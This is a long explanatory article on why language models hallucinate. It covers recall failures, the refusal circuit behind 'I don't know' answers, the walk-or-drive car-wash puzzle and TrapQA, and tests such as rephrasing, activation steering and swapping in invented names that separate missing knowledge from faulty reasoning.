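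According to Ying and colleagues' judge model, more than 80 percent of the added links were true and did not follow from the supplied facts, and over half were things the tested model could not produce when asked directly. Training a copy on only one of the question sets also raised the average on four unfamiliar ones from 27.6 to 33.9 percent, which suggests that it learned a general way to recall facts it already stored. The first copy might still have learned some new facts in training instead of getting better at recalling old ones.

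### How a gap in memory becomes a claim

A model that cannot recall a fact could decline to answer, but this was rare in WikiProfile. Fewer than 5 percent of responses were neither correct nor incorrect, although the instructions asked for only a short answer, which probably discouraged abstention. Kalai and colleagues argue that scoring rules reward guessing, but a model also needs some internal mechanism to determine whether it answers or declines.

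In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, meaning a set of connected internal features, that produces responses such as "I don't know". The circuit is active by default, so the model declines to answer when a name is unfamiliar. When the model recognises a name, "known entity" features suppress the circuit and the model answers.

This arrangement can fail because a model may recognise a name without having stored the fact it is asked for. If Varrow's name appears under hundreds of newspaper articles in the training data, none of which gives her birthday, the name is familiar enough for the features to switch off the refusal, and the model produces a date. The Anthropic researchers suggested that hallucinations often arise when the refusal circuit switches off by mistake in this way.

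On this account, a model is more likely to make a false claim about a half-familiar name than about a completely unknown one. That would fit the three wrong birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai, whose name appears on many research papers, although nobody has shown that the same circuit was responsible. It would also explain why recall failures so often lead to false claims, since the name in the question has usually appeared in the model's training data.

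The earlier paper *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found similar signals in Google's Gemma 2 and tested what they do. It used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activations into separate features. Some features responded almost exclusively to names the model could recall facts about, and others to names it could not. Strengthening the "known" feature during a question about a made-up athlete made the model more likely to invent an answer. Adjusting the features could also make it refuse questions about people it did know.

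Besides affecting refusal, the features disrupted later attention heads, which normally carry facts about a person to the point where the model produces its next word. Recognition may therefore help determine whether a stored fact reaches the answer.

The researchers found the features in the base model, before chat training, yet the same features controlled refusals in the chat version. Apparently, pretraining had already produced a signal for familiar names, and post-training then connected it to refusal. This could be one reason why post-training has only partly succeeded in teaching models to abstain, since the signal indicates whether a person is familiar to the model, not whether the model has learned the particular fact being asked about.

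These experiments show that a recognition signal can cause a model to invent an answer or refuse to give one. They did not measure what share of everyday hallucinations the signal causes. Both Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2 are also old, small models by current standards.

### Which memory failures have faded

Findings about hallucination become outdated quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited claims about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They repeated each experiment on every model and fitted a trend to estimate how much of the original effect remained at the end of that period. They counted a claim as expired if a fifth or less of the effect remained. Of the 50 claims, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had grown stronger.

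The finding that language models often invent citations no longer holds for the leading models. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, for short literature reviews and found that 55 percent of the works it cited did not exist. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a citation. Turner's commentary *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (2026) describes the rate for the leading models as at or close to zero. Some other models still invent references, and the problem can remain strong in a few of them despite the overall trend.

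Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million research papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 invented citations. Preprint servers and journals caught only a fraction of them in review. These findings do not contradict the retest, since many of the papers' writers would have used older or weaker models, and even a low error rate adds up over millions of papers. The invented references disproportionately credited scholars who were already prominent, as one would expect if a model fills gaps in its memory with the names that appear most often in its training data.

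The reversal curse, invented package names and hallucinations about niche subjects have all diminished but not disappeared. Queen and Zou measured how often the errors occur but not why they became rarer, so a drop could reflect better storage, better recall or more abstention. The difference between citations and niche subjects fits what is known about training data. A larger model with better recall can get titles right because few of them appear only once in training, whereas a niche fact may be missing from the data.

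## Wrong answers from models that have the facts

In February 2026, a question for chatbots spread on social media: if someone wants to wash their car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should they walk or drive? Li, Zhang and colleagues report in *The Model Says Walk* (2026) that all four assistants in the original post recommended walking, and that only five of 53 models in a follow-up test answered correctly across repeated trials. The wrong answers reflected a strong association between short distances and walking, and missed the unstated constraint that the car has to be at the car wash.

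These models very likely knew what a car wash is for. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a version of the question 20 times under each of several prompts. With no further instructions, the model never recommended driving, the correct answer. When the prompt told it to set out the situation and the task before recommending an action, it was right 85 percent of the time. That instruction contained no information about cars, so the model must already have had the facts it needed. However, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the same instruction worked in all 100 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it stood alone, but in only 0 to 30 percent of trials inside longer prompts written for real products.

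A knowledge-deployment failure differs from a recall failure in that the model can state the needed facts when asked for them separately, but does not use them in its answer. For example, a model that recommends walking to a nearby car wash relies on the true fact that people usually walk short distances, instead of working out that the errand requires bringing the car.

### The key-task model

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, call such errors inference misalignment, meaning that the model's answer follows a common association instead of what the prompt supports. In their simplified model of the process, a prompt contains keys, features that suggest what kind of problem it poses. Each key leads to a task, a way of treating the problem. The key "50 metres" leads to the task of choosing transport by distance, and so to "walk", while "car wash"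 leads to checking what the errand requires, and so to "drive".

The language model gives some weight to every path. For a prompt z, an answer y, a key k and a task t,

P(y | z) = Σ P(k, t | z) × P(y | z; k, t),

where the sum runs over all pairs of keys and tasks. Let π(k, t) be the frequency of a pair in the training data. Hu and colleagues mark the shortcut with s and the correct path with an asterisk, and prove that under certain assumptions

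P(y_s | z) / P(y* | z) ≳ [π(k_s, t_s) / π(k*, t*)] × [P(y_s | z; k_s, t_s) / P(y* | z; k*, t*)].

The first ratio on the right compares how common the two paths are in training, and the second compares how strongly each path leads to its own answer.

Suppose 10,000 passages about errands in the training data mention a short distance, and in 8,000 of them the distance determines the choice of transport. Suppose also that 1,000 passages mention a car wash, and 400 of them discuss what the errand requires. The shortcut of choosing by distance is then 8,000/400 = 20 times as common as reasoning from the errand's requirements. If each path leads to its answer with a probability of 0.9, the ratio of those probabilities is 1, so the odds in favour of "walk" remain 20 to 1 and the model would recommend walking about 95 percent of the time.

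The theorem assumes that once the prompt has brought up the two candidates, the rest of its wording does not affect the choice between them. This is a strong assumption, because that wording includes the user's wish to wash the car. If the whole prompt fitted the car-wash path 50 times better than the distance path, the odds in favor of the distance path would change from 20:1 to 20:50, and the model would recommend driving about 71 percent of the time. The theorem therefore describes what happens when the prompt has no such influence, but does not prove that this is true of language models.

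Hu and colleagues also give a weaker version, in which the prompt can strengthen or weaken any path by up to a factor of B. The shortcut remains stronger if its advantage in training exceeds B². With an advantage of 20, B could be as high as 4.4. They could not observe the paths in real models or count the frequencies in the training data, which is private.

Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that the weaker version is closer to the truth. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven open-weight models favoured "walk" over "drive". They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where distance is a good basis for choosing. If a model based its car-wash answer on the fact that the car must be there, distance would make no difference. In all seven models, however, the preference for walking declined with distance in much the same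 way for both trips. Mentioning the car wash cut the odds of "walk" by a factor of seven or more, but six of the models still favoured walking at short distances and switched to driving only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

### Scientists with similar biographies

Hu and colleagues built a test called TrapQA to find out whether models give wrong answers even when they have the facts. Its larger part has 2,925 questions about pairs of scientists with similar careers. Each question gives a description that broadly fits both people, followed by a detail that rules one of them out. One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the answer is Witten.

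In separate conversations, the researchers asked two yes-or-no questions, or probes, about the deciding detail. In this example, they asked whether Einstein received the prize and whether Witten did. If a model answers both correctly but still picks Einstein, the error doesn't seem to come from a missing fact. They tested four models, each at two levels of thinking, without search or other tools.

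| Model and thinking | Error rate | All errors | Both probes correct | Only one probe correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.50% | 73 | 57 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.15% | 92 | 74 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.22% | 182 | 66 | 107 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.26% | 300 | 159 | 133 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 10.56% | 309 | 140 | 152 |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.76% | 344 | 198 | 134 |
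| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.90% | 699 | 424 | 266 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning | 37.23% | 1,089 | 600 | 468 |

The last two columns count errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with low thinking made 424 of its 699 errors, or 60.66 percent, on questions where it had answered both probes correctly. The models rarely got both probes wrong. Gemini's error rates may be low partly because Gemini wrote the questions.

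Every configuration erred less often when the wrong candidate was more famous than the right one. Claude with low thinking was wrong 17.4 percent of the time in those cases and 34.2 percent otherwise. This contradicts the simplest version of the frequency theory, in which models just favour the name that appeared more often in training and should therefore err more in those cases. Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut must be an association between a particular person and an attribute, such as an award or a university. That is plausible, but they have no measurements of how common those associations are in the training data.

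### Whether a correct probe shows usable knowledge

A sceptic can object that a correct answer to an isolated probe does not prove that the model has knowledge it could use. For example, the model may have guessed, and a guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time.

The table allows a rough estimate of how much lucky guesses on the probes could matter. The estimate assumes that whenever a model got only one probe right, it knew that fact and guessed at the other. Guesses succeed as often as they fail, so there should be an equally large group of questions on which a lucky guess made both probes correct, and the model should make about as many errors on them. For Claude with low thinking, this would account for 266 of the 424 errors made with both probes correct. The remaining 158 would be 23 percent of all its errors, instead of 61 percent. Luck could account for every such error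 by Claude with high thinking and DeepSeek with reasoning, but only 18 of 74 by Gemini with high thinking.

This estimate is deliberately harsh, because a model that has stored a fact wrongly gives a wrong answer without guessing, and such errors aren't matched by lucky correct guesses. Still, the share of errors made despite full knowledge is probably lower than the published percentages, and asking each probe several times would give a better figure.

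The other reason for doubt is that the models may not fully have the facts. Calderon and colleagues require a model to answer however the question is asked, and by that standard a fact it produces only when asked directly may be half-recalled. One of Hu and colleagues' results supports this reading. When they put both scientists' full profiles in the prompt, six of the eight configurations made no errors and the worst had an error rate of 3.38 percent. The models could evidently compare two profiles and rule one out, but they had trouble recalling the deciding fact when the question didn't ask for it.

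The original question already contains both names and the award, so it offers nearly the same cues as the probes and lacks only a direct request to check. The failure may be closely related to a recall failure, but adding the fact to the training data again would not obviously help, whereas asking the model to check might.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers wrote 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and added numbers that encourage calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8 percent of the time, but this figure is a poor guide to everyday use because the researchers selected requests that made models fail. In some responses, the model pointed out the problem and then carried out the request anyway. The researchers took these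 cases from four models and asked about the underlying fact alone. Each model answered correctly more than 90 percent of the time. The models therefore had the knowledge in those cases, but they had already shown this by mentioning the problem, so the result is weaker evidence about responses that never mentioned it.

### Everyday constraints

The other part of TrapQA has 500 everyday questions, each with two options. In one, a payroll office scans receipts, while a toll agency requires the original receipt for a refund, and the user asks what to give payroll. The right answer is a copy, but a model chose the original. Gemini was wrong on 3.6 percent of these questions, GPT on 8.8 percent, Claude on 16.2 percent and DeepSeek on 36.4 percent. Missing factual knowledge is a poor explanation for these errors, because the prompt contains the information needed to choose correctly. Some of the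 answers are debatable, though. In one question, the marked answer is to send a projection operator a chat message during a live show rather than walk up to them, and a stage crew might disagree.

A correct answer doesn't necessarily show sound reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the seven models Li and colleagues tested, did recommend driving to the car wash. But it only weakly favoured walking even when the destination was a coffee shop 10 metres away, so it may have been right about the car wash only because it leans towards driving in general.

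To detect this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by a small edit. Changing "couch" to "lamp", for example, removes the constraint that the object is too heavy to carry, which reverses the sensible choice. They tested ten models in the versions available in July 2026. When the constraint was absent, the models acted as if it applied in 12 to 39 percent of responses, compared with 10 percent for people. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never missed a real constraint but responded to absent ones 18 percent of the time, a fault that an error rate based only on questions with a constraint would not show.

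The models still did worst when something had to be physically present, as at the car wash. Together they chose correctly 73 percent of the time in these cases, compared with at least 92 percent for every other kind of constraint. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, the models recommended driving in only 46 percent of responses on average.

### Getting easy questions right every time

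A model that sometimes recommends driving and sometimes walking has the facts it needs but does not use them reliably. Google DeepMind researchers measured this kind of inconsistency in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026). They tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, more than half of them about images. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. At least three out of four people solved each original, and every question had caused at least one earlier model to fail.

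The researchers collected six responses to each question. If c of the six are correct, the estimated chance that four responses are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

the number of ways to choose four correct responses divided by the number of ways to choose any four. A single error in six reduces this to 5/15, or one third. Multiplying the figures for a family's four questions gives the chance of getting all 16 responses right.

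| Model | Single response correct | At least one of 16 correct | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100.0% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100.0% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100.0% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, since they solve at least one variant in nearly every family. This assumes that a model that solves one variant is able to solve the others. GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.9 percent chance of answering a question correctly at least once in four tries, barely above its 97.8 percent chance in one try. Most of its failures therefore came from a few questions that it got wrong every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed and half from questions that it sometimes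 answered correctly. People answered the original questions correctly 90.8 percent of the time on a single try, but the researchers did not test whether people could do so repeatedly.

About 73 percent of the wrong answers came from models misperceiving an image, for example by miscounting objects, so they never had the right information. A smaller group of errors came from models that did have the right information. In 42 of 132 failures at simple text procedures, the model worked out the correct result and then gave a different final answer. Most of the 132 failures were by small models.

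### Older tests and where they stand

Many findings had faded in Queen and Zou's retest, so earlier evidence of this failure needs checking against newer models. Some of that evidence came from altered puzzles. In the traditional riddle, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. If the boat holds all three, one crossing is enough, but a model may still give the familiar seven-step solution. Kelly and colleagues found that 8 percent of wrong answers in their exam, or less than 1 percent of all responses, either solved the familiar version of a changed question or accepted a false premise. The failure still occurs, and the rate on altered puzzles could be much higher because most of the exam's questions were of other kinds.

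Counterfactual tasks change the rules instead of the details. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 did much better at familiar tasks than at versions with unfamiliar rules, such as addition in base 9, where 27 + 35 is 63 instead of 62. Humanity's First Exam tests a similar skill, manipulating symbols strictly by rule while ignoring their meaning. On the group of mathematical and rule-following questions that includes this skill, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3 percent for getting all 16 responses right. The best current models can therefore follow simple unfamiliar rules very reliably, at least when they think first. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's thinking from high to low, its score on the same group fell from 97.5 to 55.1 percent.

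Two-fact composition requires a model to find one fact and use it to look up another. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* describes an experiment that Mor Geva's group at Tel Aviv University published in 2024. The researchers asked models to name the mother of the singer of "Superstition". The models readily identified the singer, Stevie Wonder, but sometimes did so in a layer too late for the remaining layers to identify his mother. Larger models had the same problem because they also tended to use the first half of their layers to find the first fact.

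That limit applies to a single pass through the network. A model that writes "Stevie Wonder" in its thinking can start the second lookup with the name already in its context, so the finding now matters mainly for answers given without thinking. Ying and colleagues also got gains from writing out missing links, which is consistent with this.

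## Tests that separate missing knowledge from ungrounded reasoning

A wrong answer alone does not show whether the model failed to store a fact, recall it, apply it or reason correctly. Researchers can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time, such as the question's wording or the facts in the prompt, and checking whether the error goes away. Those with access to the model's weights can also alter its activations.

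### Asking the same question in other words

In October 2026, Kim and colleagues proposed a test based on rephrasing. They call a confident wrong answer a semantic illusion if the model answers correctly when the question is rephrased, and a confabulation if it never does. The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology, where many people asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Because Kim and colleagues reserve "hallucination" for confident errors, they put expressed uncertainty, such as "I don't know" or "I'm not sure, but maybe 1945", in a separate category.

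To apply the test, a researcher takes a question that the model answered wrongly and tries a set of variations. These may change the wording, the instructions or the settings that control how the program picks tokens, but they must not add hints. The label depends on all the responses, including the original one:

- **Semantic illusion:** at least one response is correct.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no response is correct, but at least one expresses uncertainty.
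- **Confabulation:** every response is wrong and confident.

Kim and colleagues tried this on short factual questions with two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using 30 paraphrases of each question. About ten paraphrases were enough, since labels based on ten agreed with labels based on all 30 at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

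When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62 percent of the errors were semantic illusions, 36 percent were confabulations and 2 percent were expressed uncertainty. When the researchers also told the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the shares became 64, 4 and 32 percent, so most of the confabulations had turned into expressed uncertainty. However, a single "I don't know" among all the responses is enough to change the label, even if the original prompt still produced a confident falsehood. The 4 percent therefore understates how often a user would get a confident error that no rephrasing corrects.

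If the labels reflect a real difference, simple changes at the time of answering should correct semantic illusions, while correcting confabulations should require outside information. Kim and colleagues tested this by re-evaluating 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Methods based on estimates of the model's uncertainty corrected about 30 percent of the semantic illusions they detected, but only 4 percent of the confabulations. Methods that supplied external knowledge corrected about 20 percent of confabulations, but they also did better on semantic illusions.

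The detectors also flagged expressed uncertainty more often than either kind of hallucination, although those errors are the least dangerous because a reader can already see the doubt in the answer. When the labelling included the "I don't know" instruction, the uncertainty-based detectors missed half of the remaining confabulations.

These results fit the prediction, but question difficulty could explain them more simply. A question that a model gets wrong in every wording is probably harder, and most methods would do worse on harder questions. Kim and colleagues point out that the methods never saw the paraphrases, and that the gap also appeared for methods that don't use rephrasing. That rules out a purely circular result, but not difficulty as the cause.

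### What rephrasing can miss

The labels depend on which prompts the researcher tries. One correct response is enough for the label "semantic illusion", so trying another paraphrase can change a confabulation to a semantic illusion but never the reverse. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the confabulation rate as an upper limit on how often the model cannot access the knowledge it needs.

Lucky guesses weaken that limit. Suppose a model has not stored a fact but has a 5 percent chance of guessing it on each attempt. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Over 30 attempts it is about 79 percent. A researcher who accepted one correct answer as sufficient would then wrongly conclude that the model had stored the fact. Kim and colleagues checked that their paraphrases did not give the answer away, but a model can guess without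 a hint. Many of their semantic illusions were also fragile. For the median one, Gemma answered 17 percent of the paraphrases correctly and Llama 13 percent. Requiring several correct answers would give better evidence that a model had stored the fact.

Earlier turns in a conversation can also change the result. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) pressed models with false corrections until they accepted a wrong answer to a question they had previously got right, then asked the question again. In 46 such cases, Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly 16 times with the whole conversation in its context, and 42 times when the researchers kept the final question identical but replaced the conversation before it with just the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. They found no statistically reliable difference for the Qwen and DeepSeek models they also tested this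 way, but it is still safer to start a new conversation for each test question.

A model may know a fact but never state it, however often it is asked. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) gave three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They also trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's activations whether a proposed answer was correct. For 9 percent of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

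A rephrasing test might classify these errors as confabulations, even though the models contained information that favoured the right answer. But Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording of each question, and the models might have given some of the correct answers if the questions had been paraphrased. They also had to add the correct answer to the list, so this is evidence that the models could recognise the answer, not that they could recall it.

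### Knowledge and certainty

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) classifies errors by both whether the model has the fact it needs and how certain it is of its wrong answer.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Model has the fact** | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| **Model lacks the fact** | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

Certainty here refers to the model's probabilities, whereas Kim and colleagues judge confidence by the wording of the answer. The two can differ. A model that gives "9 March" as Tilda Varrow's birthday with a probability of 0.03 has low certainty, so the error falls under "informed hedging" even if the answer the user sees contains no hedge.

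Simhi and colleagues tested three small models, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, on two sets of general-knowledge questions. Each model answered every question six times. The researchers counted a model as knowing a fact if all six answers were right, and as lacking it if none were. They set aside the rest, less than 6 percent of the questions.

They then took the questions that a model had answered correctly all six times and put other text before each one, such as an instruction to be accurate, a request from a nervous user, or a story about two students preparing for a test. The models now answered 3 to 14 percent of these questions wrongly. Llama, for example, had given the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and accurate. The new prompts also contained one example question and answer instead of three, which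 may account for some of the errors.

### Activation steering as a test

The researchers used activation steering to check these labels without relying on more questions. This technique changes a model's activations while it answers but leaves its weights unchanged.

They first recorded activations at the end of many right and wrong answers. Let F be the average for right answers and H the average for wrong ones. The difference F − H points from a typical wrong answer towards a typical right one. While the model works on a new question, the program replaces an activation E with

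E′ = E + α(F − H),

where α controls the strength of the push. Real activations contain many numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If F is (2, 5) and H is (4, 1), the difference is (−2, 4). With α at 0.5, an activation of (3, 2) becomes (2, 4). Simhi and colleagues applied such changes to 48 attention heads, the ones whose activations best distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

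Steering of this kind adds no information about Greenland's national animal, so if it corrects the answer, the model had presumably stored the fact already. Simhi and colleagues report that steering corrected up to 22 percent of the errors a model made despite having the knowledge, and less than 8 percent of those it made without the knowledge. On TriviaQA, one of the two question sets, it corrected 13 to 21 percent of the first kind and 5 to 7 percent of the second.

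This supports the distinction between the two groups, but steering is a poor way to classify a single error. Suppose it corrects 20 of 100 errors where the model had the fact and 6 of 100 where it didn't. The model then had the fact in 77 percent of the corrected cases (20 of 26) and 46 percent of the uncorrected ones (80 of 174). A successful correction is therefore fairly good evidence of stored knowledge, but a failed one is almost no evidence either way, since 46 percent is close to the 50 percent in the full set of errors.

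Steering also corrected a few of the errors attributed to missing knowledge. The six-answer test may have missed some stored facts, or steering may have moved the model to a different guess that happened to be right. Steering requires access to a model's activations, so outside researchers cannot use it on most commercial chatbots.

### Certain and wrong

Many detection methods assume that a model is uncertain when it hallucinates. To test this, Simhi and colleagues measured certainty using the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next highest, and semantic entropy. To calculate semantic entropy, a program generates several answers and groups those that mean the same thing. The entropy is low when most answers fall into one group. For each measure, the researchers chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

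Between 9 and 43 percent of the errors that models made despite knowing the facts were above the certainty threshold, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. If a model knew the facts for 1,000 questions and got 100 of them wrong, 9 to 43 of those errors would be high-certainty hallucinations.

These errors recur across prompts too often to be only noise around the threshold. An earlier paper, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), compared two prompts, one written as a child asking for help with a school project and the other containing the story about two students. It measured overlap as the number of questions that produced a high-certainty error under both prompts, divided by the number that did so under at least one. For Llama on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by token probability, the overlap was 27 percent, compared with less than 4 percent for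 random sets of errors of the same size.

A system that abstains only when its certainty is low will miss errors made with high certainty. In *HACK*, such methods did well on hallucinations in general but much worse on high-certainty ones. Classifiers that use the model's activations did better on those. The models tested all date from 2024 and have at most 27 billion parameters, so the rates may differ for current chatbots.

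### A constructed example

Suppose a user asks a model which of two British crystallographers, Kathleen Lonsdale or Dorothy Hodgkin, was younger when elected a Fellow of the Royal Society. Lonsdale was born in 1903 and elected in 1945. Hodgkin was born in 1910 and elected in 1947. Subtracting the years gives about 42 for Lonsdale and 37 for Hodgkin, so the right answer is Hodgkin, but the model answers "Lonsdale". The scientists and dates are real, but the example and the model's answers are made up to show how the tests fit together.

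The observer asks for each of the four dates in separate conversations, several times each. Hu and colleagues used yes-or-no probes for this, but a year is harder to guess, especially several times in a row. If the model gets all four dates right, a memory failure is an unlikely explanation.

**Rephrasing the question** can help show whether the model lacks a fact or failed to recall it. Suppose the model gives the wrong year for Hodgkin's election. The observer asks for the year in about ten different ways, and also gives the model the start of an encyclopedia article to complete, as in WikiProfile. If the correct year, 1947, appears repeatedly, the problem was recall. If it never appears, the model probably did not store it. Getting the same wrong year every time may mean the model stored the fact wrongly, while a different year each time looks more like guessing.

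The observer should also rephrase the original comparison. One version can go further and tell the model to work out both ages before answering, without supplying any dates. If the model then answers correctly, it had the facts and could compare them, but did not do so when first asked.

One test is to supply the fact that may be missing. The observer adds Hodgkin's election year to the prompt and asks the original question again. A correct answer suggests that the model can do the reasoning, but it does not prove that the model lacked the year. The model may have known the year but not used it until the prompt drew attention to it.

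**This test replaces real names with invented ones.** The observer now writes that Mara Quill was born in 1903 and elected in 1945, and that Ines Dorn was born in 1910 and elected in 1947. The model learned nothing about either woman in training, so it has to use the stated dates.

Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, carried out this kind of swap on a large scale. They built two matching collections of documents, one with real names and one with invented names. Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent, for instance, and the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. The relationships between people, places and institutions stayed the same, so both versions of a question required the same reasoning. They define the knowledge advantage gap as

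KA = P_real − P_invented,

where each P is the model's performance on one version. A model that scores 90 percent with real names and 70 percent with invented ones has a gap of 20 points. Giving models access to the documents improved their performance on both versions, but did not close the gap.

Gu and colleagues warn that failure on the invented version alone is ambiguous, because the reasoning may be too hard or the model may lack background knowledge it usually relies on. The observer should therefore also ask about Lonsdale and Hodgkin, with all four dates in the prompt. If the model is right about Quill and Dorn but wrong about the real scientists, it can make the comparison, and something associated with the real names is interfering. For example, Lonsdale was one of the first two women the society elected, and the model may be confusing "first" with "youngest". If the model gets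 both versions wrong, the reasoning is more likely at fault.

If the model writes out its reasoning, an observer can check the dates separately from the inference. "Lonsdale was elected in 1945 and Hodgkin in 1947, so Lonsdale was younger" has true premises, but the conclusion does not follow. A wrong date followed by correct subtraction suggests faulty recall. The written steps may not be what produced the answer, however, so they are only one piece of evidence among several.

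| Test | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Deployment failure | Invalid inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for each fact alone | At least one wrong | At least one wrong | All right | All right |
| Rephrase the question about the missing fact | Still wrong | Right in some wordings | Not needed | Not needed |
| Tell the model to work out both ages first | Still wrong | Sometimes right | Usually right | Usually still wrong |
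| Supply the facts | Right | Right | Usually right | Still wrong |
| Use invented names and state the facts | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Inspect the steps | Wrong or invented date | Wrong or invented date | Relevant dates missing or ignored | Right dates, faulty step |

The table applies only when the model has one fault. If it lacks Hodgkin's election year and also compares ages badly, supplying the year will not correct the answer. The observer would then have to state all the facts and test the reasoning separately.

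A bias towards one answer can also look like bad reasoning. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer* (2026) describes a model with 0.6 billion parameters that had to judge whether conclusions followed from their premises. It answered "yes" every time, so it was right only on the half that were valid. But its score for "yes" usually exceeded its score for "no" by more when the conclusion was valid. Changing only how large this gap had to be to count as a "yes" raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. The model could therefore distinguish many valid conclusions from invalid ones, although its answers did not show it. In the crystallographer example, the observer can check for a simple bias like this by reversing the order of the two names.

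### A fact that appears only with thinking

Suppose instead that the missing fact is the year of Lonsdale's election. With thinking off, the model never gives 1945, even when the observer rephrases the question or supplies the opening of an encyclopedia article. Going by the table, this looks like an encoding failure. With thinking on, the model writes that Lonsdale was one of the society's first two women Fellows and that the society first elected women in 1945, then gives the right year.

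The model may have stored the year of Lonsdale's election and needed help to recall it, or it may never have stored the year and inferred it from the other two facts. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found two ways thinking helps models recall facts even when a question requires no chain of reasoning. Generating more tokens gives a model more computation, whatever their content, and writing down related facts can make the answer easier to retrieve. The sentence about the society's first women Fellows could therefore have helped the model recall the year or served as a premise for inferring it, and its wording would be the same in either case.

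Calderon and colleagues call this pattern "inference without encoding", but they acknowledge that the model may have encoded some of these facts without their tests detecting it. A further test would replace the thinking with meaningless filler of the same length. If the model still answered 1945, it would not have needed the written premises. That would favour recall, although the model could have made the inference internally. If it failed, both explanations would remain possible, because the thinking could also have helped by reminding the model of the answer, which filler could not do.

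The user gets a correct, supported answer either way. The difference matters more to a developer deciding whether to add training data or improve recall. By thinking, a model can work out a fact it never stored only if other stored facts imply it. Other stored facts imply the year of Lonsdale's election but not Tilda Varrow's birthday.

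## Logical hallucination: conclusions that do not follow

A model produces a logical hallucination if it concludes that Kathleen Lonsdale was elected at a younger age than Dorothy Hodgkin just because Lonsdale was elected first. Two terms from logic help define this kind of error.

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are also true.

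| Argument | Valid | Sound | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prime numbers are odd. 2 is prime. So 2 is odd. | Yes | No | False |
| All primes above 2 are odd. 7 is odd. So 7 is prime. | No | No | True |
| All primes above 2 are odd. 7 is a prime above 2. So 7 is odd. | Yes | Yes | True |

The reasoning in the argument about 2 is valid, but the conclusion is false because a premise is false. If a model produced this argument, it would be a factual hallucination. The argument that 7 is prime has true premises and a true conclusion, but the conclusion does not follow from the premises, since the same reasoning would also imply that 9 is prime. A grader who checked only the answer would miss this logical hallucination.

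Most everyday reasoning is not valid in this strict sense. Wet streets make it likely that it has rained, but someone may have washed them. A model can reasonably conclude that it has probably rained, but it makes a mistake if it presents the rain as certain.

### Narrow and broad definitions

Researchers define logical hallucination differently. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of AI agents in industrial work, defines it roughly as invalidity, where the reasoning does not follow from its premises even when those premises are correct. In *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, Li and colleagues instead define it by contradictions within a response. This definition misses many invalid steps. For example, the argument that 7 is prime is invalid but contains no contradiction.

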